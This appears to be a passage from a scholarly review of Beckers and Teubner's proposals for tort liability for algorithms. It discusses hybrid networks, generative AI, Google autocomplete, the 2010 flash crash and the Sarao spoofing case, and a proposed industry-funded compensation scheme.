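In *A Thinking in Networks*, the introduction to *Network Responsibility* (2022), Rónán Condon also approaches liability through networks, arguing that tort law needs a concept of responsibility for network failures that includes individual and organisational liability. Condon's main example is the European system of technical standards rather than groups of people and software. The argument also runs in a different order from that of Beckers and Teubner, who turn to the network only when principal-agent liability does not apply. They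 still cite Condon's concept as an advanced one and endorse the proposal to link the liability of private and public bodies.

They also cite Anat Lior's article *The AI Accident Network* (2021) in support of network liability for digital systems. But they list a 2020 article by Lior among works that treat algorithms in general as agents of human principals, an approach they reject as too uniform. Lior's work therefore supports the use of network ideas, but not clearly the division into three regimes.

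### Making the group a legal person

A more radical solution would give the hybrid full legal personality. The association of journalists and algorithms would then have its own rights and obligations, and Weber would sue it directly. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner propose this for future law and offer network liability as the solution under existing law. They explain in the chapter for Heinlein and Huchler that the law does not yet have the doctrines that full personality would require.

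At the other extreme, courts could give the hybrid no legal status and merely consider a contract's purpose when interpreting a computer's declarations and the parties' duties. Beckers and Teubner prefer a middle course in which the algorithm counts as a node in the network, a status different from the limited legal personhood they give a single software assistant. García-Micó reads the English edition as giving limited capacity to the network, not the algorithm.

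Full personality would make the law simpler to state, but Weber would gain little from it unless someone put money into the association. If liability were limited to the association's own assets, the producer and the newspaper would owe nothing, as with an e-person. Network liability avoids this by making the members directly liable. But courts probably could not introduce it without legislation. Beckers and Teubner write that current law provides no liability for a human-machine association, and a judge would have to make businesses pay although none of them had breached a duty.

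### Generative AI and autocomplete

With generative AI, it can be hard to tell an assistant from a member of a hybrid. The German edition describes two uses, repeated exchanges with ChatGPT (page 22) and delegated writing (page 23). There is no sharp line between them, but who pays damages depends on which use it is.

Suppose an advertising agency asks a chatbot for a text about a client's competitor and publishes it, and the text contains a false statement. If the chatbot acted as an assistant, the agency pays for the whole loss. If the agency revised the text with the chatbot over twenty rounds, a court may treat the two as a hybrid. The chatbot's producer then pays first and the agency owes only its share, so the agency pays less even though it took a larger part in the writing.

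It can also be possible to tell who did what despite close cooperation. A chat service can store every request and answer, so the record may show where the false statement first appeared, in which case network liability would not apply. A better example of a hybrid is a text that changes gradually. The agency asks several times for stronger wording, the chatbot complies, and a cautious suspicion becomes an accusation, though no single step looks wrong. Even then, a court may well decide that the agency should have compared the final text with the facts.

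Google's autocomplete, which suggests search terms as a person types, is also hard to classify. Beckers and Teubner treat it as a digital assistant, while García-Micó treats it as a case of interconnection. One could also call it a hybrid, since the suggestions depend partly on what millions of people have searched for.

A footnote in the 2023 article counts against García-Micó's reading. Beckers and Teubner write there that principal-agent or network liability applies when legal analysis identifies human involvement. Google runs autocomplete for its own service, so a human organisation is obviously behind it. Whether autocomplete is an assistant or part of a hybrid then makes little difference to the victim, because Google is both user and producer and would be the first defendant either way. Google could hardly recover a share from everyone who had typed in a damaging search.

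Ordinary law already covers part of this problem. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google does not generally have to check suggestions in advance but must act once it learns that one unlawfully violates someone's rights. The new regimes would matter mainly for harm done before Google learns of the violation.

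## The 2010 flash crash and compensation from an industry fund

Beckers and Teubner illustrate fund liability with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it together, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote their report at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

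High-frequency traders, firms whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They also traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume. Because the mutual fund's program based its selling on trading volume, it then sent even more sell orders (CNNMoney, 2010).

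In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, the SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) reported that orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. But many firms had stopped trading individual shares because they no longer trusted the prices. Procter & Gamble fell by 36 per cent, and some shares sold for a penny or less. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

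Investors who held their shares throughout suffered no lasting loss. The victims were those who sold near the bottom, often through automatic stop-loss orders. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60 per cent above or below pre-crash prices, but this did not help anyone who had sold Procter & Gamble at its lowest price.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis partly from home in west London. Beckers and Teubner misspell his name as "Saro" in their 2023 article. They write that the US Department of Justice held Sarao responsible for the crash, but later attribute the search for a culprit to the US Treasury. The Department of Justice brought criminal charges, and the CFTC brought a civil case.

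Both cases concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and moved them with the price so that nobody would fill them. The program allegedly ran for more than two hours immediately before the crash, but the CFTC claimed only that this contributed to the market conditions that led to it.

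The indictment had 22 counts. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally over about five years, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The spoofing count concerned a day in March 2014, but in the department's *Plea Agreement* (2016) he also admitted activating the program about 14 times on the day of the crash. While it was active, its orders made up on average over 20 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini order book.

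Sarao also admitted the allegations in the civil case (CFTC, 2016) and accepted a permanent trading ban. The court ordered him to pay $38 million (Jeffs, 2016, *Sarao fined $38m by US court for spoofing*). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*). People still disagreed then about how much he had contributed to the crash (BloombergQuint, *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*).

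Beckers and Teubner go further than these records when they write that spoofing triggered the crash. They still call the search for one responsible person futile, because they think most of the damage came from high-frequency trading algorithms so similar that they reinforced one another. The CFTC's complaint supports them in alleging that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days, so the program alone cannot explain why the market collapsed on that day in particular.

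Beckers and Teubner's explanation of the crash is also incomplete. They do not mention the mutual fund's $4.1 billion sale, although they cite the regulators' report. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded E-minis when prices fell. Berman reported that these firms did not appear to have directly caused the wave of selling, though they sold as prices declined. The crash seems to have required several causes together, including a huge sale, nervous investors and firms that stopped buying. This supports Beckers and Teubner's view that no single person caused the damage, but not their claim that it came mainly from similar algorithms.

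### Why the other two regimes do not apply

To use principal-agent liability, a victim must identify the algorithm that made a wrongful decision. The regulators could identify the traders, since the data Kirilenko and colleagues used listed the buyer's and seller's accounts for every E-mini trade. But these records do not show which program caused the price to collapse. An order that would be harmless on a normal afternoon can add to a crash when thousands of other programs react to it.

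The mutual fund's program is easy to identify, but it followed a fixed rule, so it did not decide autonomously in the sense the first regime requires. An investor could try to sue the company for choosing such a crude rule, but it would be hard to show that a seller owes other investors a duty to sell slowly.

Network liability requires close cooperation between people and software, but the trading firms were competitors and their programs interacted by chance. Beckers and Teubner call such algorithms a swarm, which is neither an organisation nor a network. The investors who lost money had no dealings with the algorithms or influence over them. In the German edition (page 21), Beckers and Teubner say this liability gap is probably the hardest to correct.

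The boundary between the fund and the other liability regimes is not entirely clear. Beckers and Teubner write that nobody could have intervened at the speed of the crash, and that a case with human involvement belongs under one of the other regimes. But the firms Berman's colleagues interviewed described people deciding to stop trading, and the firms' withdrawal made the fall in share prices worse. The fund would hardly ever pay if any human decision ruled it out. The exclusion makes sense only if the human involvement lets a court attribute the harm to a particular user or hybrid.

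### How the fund would work

A statute would first define a risk pool, the group of businesses that together create the danger. Membership would be compulsory, as Ochs reports from the German edition (page 235). The law would attribute the wrongful act to the pool, so a victim would not have to trace it to one member. For financial markets, Beckers and Teubner would include the users and producers of trading algorithms in the pool. It would probably cover the mutual fund company, and perhaps the maker of the standard trading platform that Sarao had modified.

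A pool would be harder to define for social media, where Beckers and Teubner also expect swarms of bots to influence public opinion. Many people who run bots are anonymous and have no market share on which to base a contribution.

Members pay into the fund in two stages. Before any harm occurs, each pays according to its market share, which in financial markets would be a small fee for market access. After a crash, the agency that runs the fund can demand more money from the members best able to solve the problem. Beckers and Teubner cite an earlier version of *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) to support industry financing. Full insurance would also compensate victims, but García-Micó writes that Beckers and Teubner prefer a fund because it preserves liability law's influence on how businesses behave.

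Suppose three firms have paid €10 million into a fund, and a crash causes €16 million of losses that qualify for compensation. The agency has to raise another €6 million. Firm C has only a fifth of the market, but it could slow down the orders because it runs the software they all pass through. The agency therefore makes C pay 60 per cent of the €6 million and the other two firms 20 per cent each.

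| Firm | Market share | Advance payment | Later payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €5.0 million | €1.2 million | €6.2 million |
| B | 30% | €3.0 million | €1.2 million | €4.2 million |
| C | 20% | €2.0 million | €3.6 million | €5.6 million |

If market share alone determined the payments, C would owe €3.2 million. Even if it did nothing wrong, C pays €2.4 million more because it can do more to prevent the next crash. This gives C a reason to install a safeguard now, but it could also discourage other firms from developing the ability to fix such problems. The agency could avoid this by reducing the later payment of any firm that had already installed good safeguards. The advance payments have a similar weakness, because a careful firm pays as much as a reckless one of the same size.

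The agency would also decide victims' claims and could order members to repair the damage. For the future, it could require them to make automated actions reversible, build firewalls between systems or slow down their trading. As a last resort, it could shut a dangerous system down.

The flash crash offers some support for these powers, since E-mini prices stabilised after a pause of only five seconds. But it shows that the agency should usually direct such orders at the whole market. Berman found that many firms had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times and made the disorder worse. Within months of the crash, and without needing a compensation fund, the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent or more in five minutes.

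### The Superfund and the case for starting in the EU

Beckers and Teubner take the US Superfund as their model. Congress created it in 1980 to deal with land polluted by hazardous waste, and financed it largely through taxes on the oil and chemical industries. The government can use the money to clean up a site, or it can order those responsible to do so. Beckers and Teubner want a similar "digital clean-up", in which the agency would pay for the losses after a crash and also order firms to change the trading system.

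The Superfund is a better comparison for repairs than for compensation. Beckers and Teubner write that it also aims to compensate individuals, but it does not generally pay people for illness or for a fall in the value of their homes. It requires cleanup from businesses connected to the particular site, such as its owners and the companies that sent waste there, whereas Beckers and Teubner would choose businesses for their capacity to solve the problem. The Superfund's history also shows that industry funding can lapse, because Congress let the industry taxes expire in 1995 and did not restore them until the 2020s.

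Beckers and Teubner would prefer a worldwide agreement administered by national agencies, since connected algorithms cause harm across borders. They consider such an agreement hard to reach and propose an EU fund first. According to García-Micó, they rely in the English edition (page 136) on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU standards to spread because international businesses find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. In the German edition (page 250), they also expect that a European fund could become a global solution.

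This is plausible for technical safeguards. If a firm has to build a speed limit into its trading software for Europe, it may well use the same software in Chicago. Fund contributions are different, because a firm can pay them in the EU without paying anything elsewhere. An EU fund would also have done little for most victims of the flash crash, which took place on American exchanges. Other countries would have to set up their own funds, and until they did, some firms could move their trading to markets without a fee.

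### Proving that algorithms broke the law

The fund would pay only if a breach of a duty in contract or tort caused the damage and a court or agency could attribute that breach to the connected algorithms. For financial markets, Beckers and Teubner also count breaches of trading regulations. Without these conditions, the fund would insure investors against market losses, as strict liability would in Li's case.

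The flash crash might not meet this condition. The mutual fund's sale was large but apparently lawful. High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern, and the E-mini market had no rule obliging anyone to keep buying. The clearest breach was Sarao's spoofing, but that was a deliberate human act, so a victim would first have to sue Sarao. The victim would then face the causation problem that the industry fund is supposed to solve.

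Beckers and Teubner describe this kind of case as one where each algorithm acts correctly but their combined effect causes the damage. If so, there may be no individual breach. Attributing the wrong to the pool removes the need to identify which member committed it, but someone still has to explain which rule the pool broke. The article's rules do not settle who must prove this, or how.

One solution would be to define duties for the market as a whole. A regulation could, for example, forbid automated trading from moving a share's price by more than 10 per cent in five minutes unless there is relevant news. An agency could establish a breach from price records without examining any single program. The fund would then come close to strict liability for large crashes, since it would pay even if every firm had followed all its own rules. That may be acceptable if the limit is high enough to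 exclude ordinary volatility, but Beckers and Teubner would have to accept a regime closer to strict liability than the one they propose.

The agency should do the investigating in any case. A private investor could not have reconstructed the crash, and even the SEC needed about three months to assemble the share-trading data. Berman supported a single record of all orders and trades, which would have made that work much faster. Access to such a record would help a fund at least as much as a rule about the burden of proof.

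### Whether connected algorithms are outside society

The tension Ochs finds between the book's two social theories is most relevant here. Systems theory treats society as made up of communication, and Beckers and Teubner place connected algorithms outside society because they process information without communicating with people. Actor-network theory, which Beckers and Teubner use for hybrids, doesn't allow this separation.

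Beckers and Teubner defend using several theories on a principle they call "transversality". That principle explains why they use both theories, but it does not reconcile them where they conflict. Ochs gives the conflict little weight because Beckers and Teubner are applying social theory rather than developing it.

The three sets of rules can operate together, as Ochs says, but the choice of theory may affect which of them applies. Investors had placed the stop-loss orders involved in the 6 May crash, managers had set the limits at which their firms stopped trading, and the exchange had designed the five-second pause. A court that followed actor-network theory could treat all of them and the software as one very large hybrid. Its members would then have to pay, because network liability takes priority over the fund.
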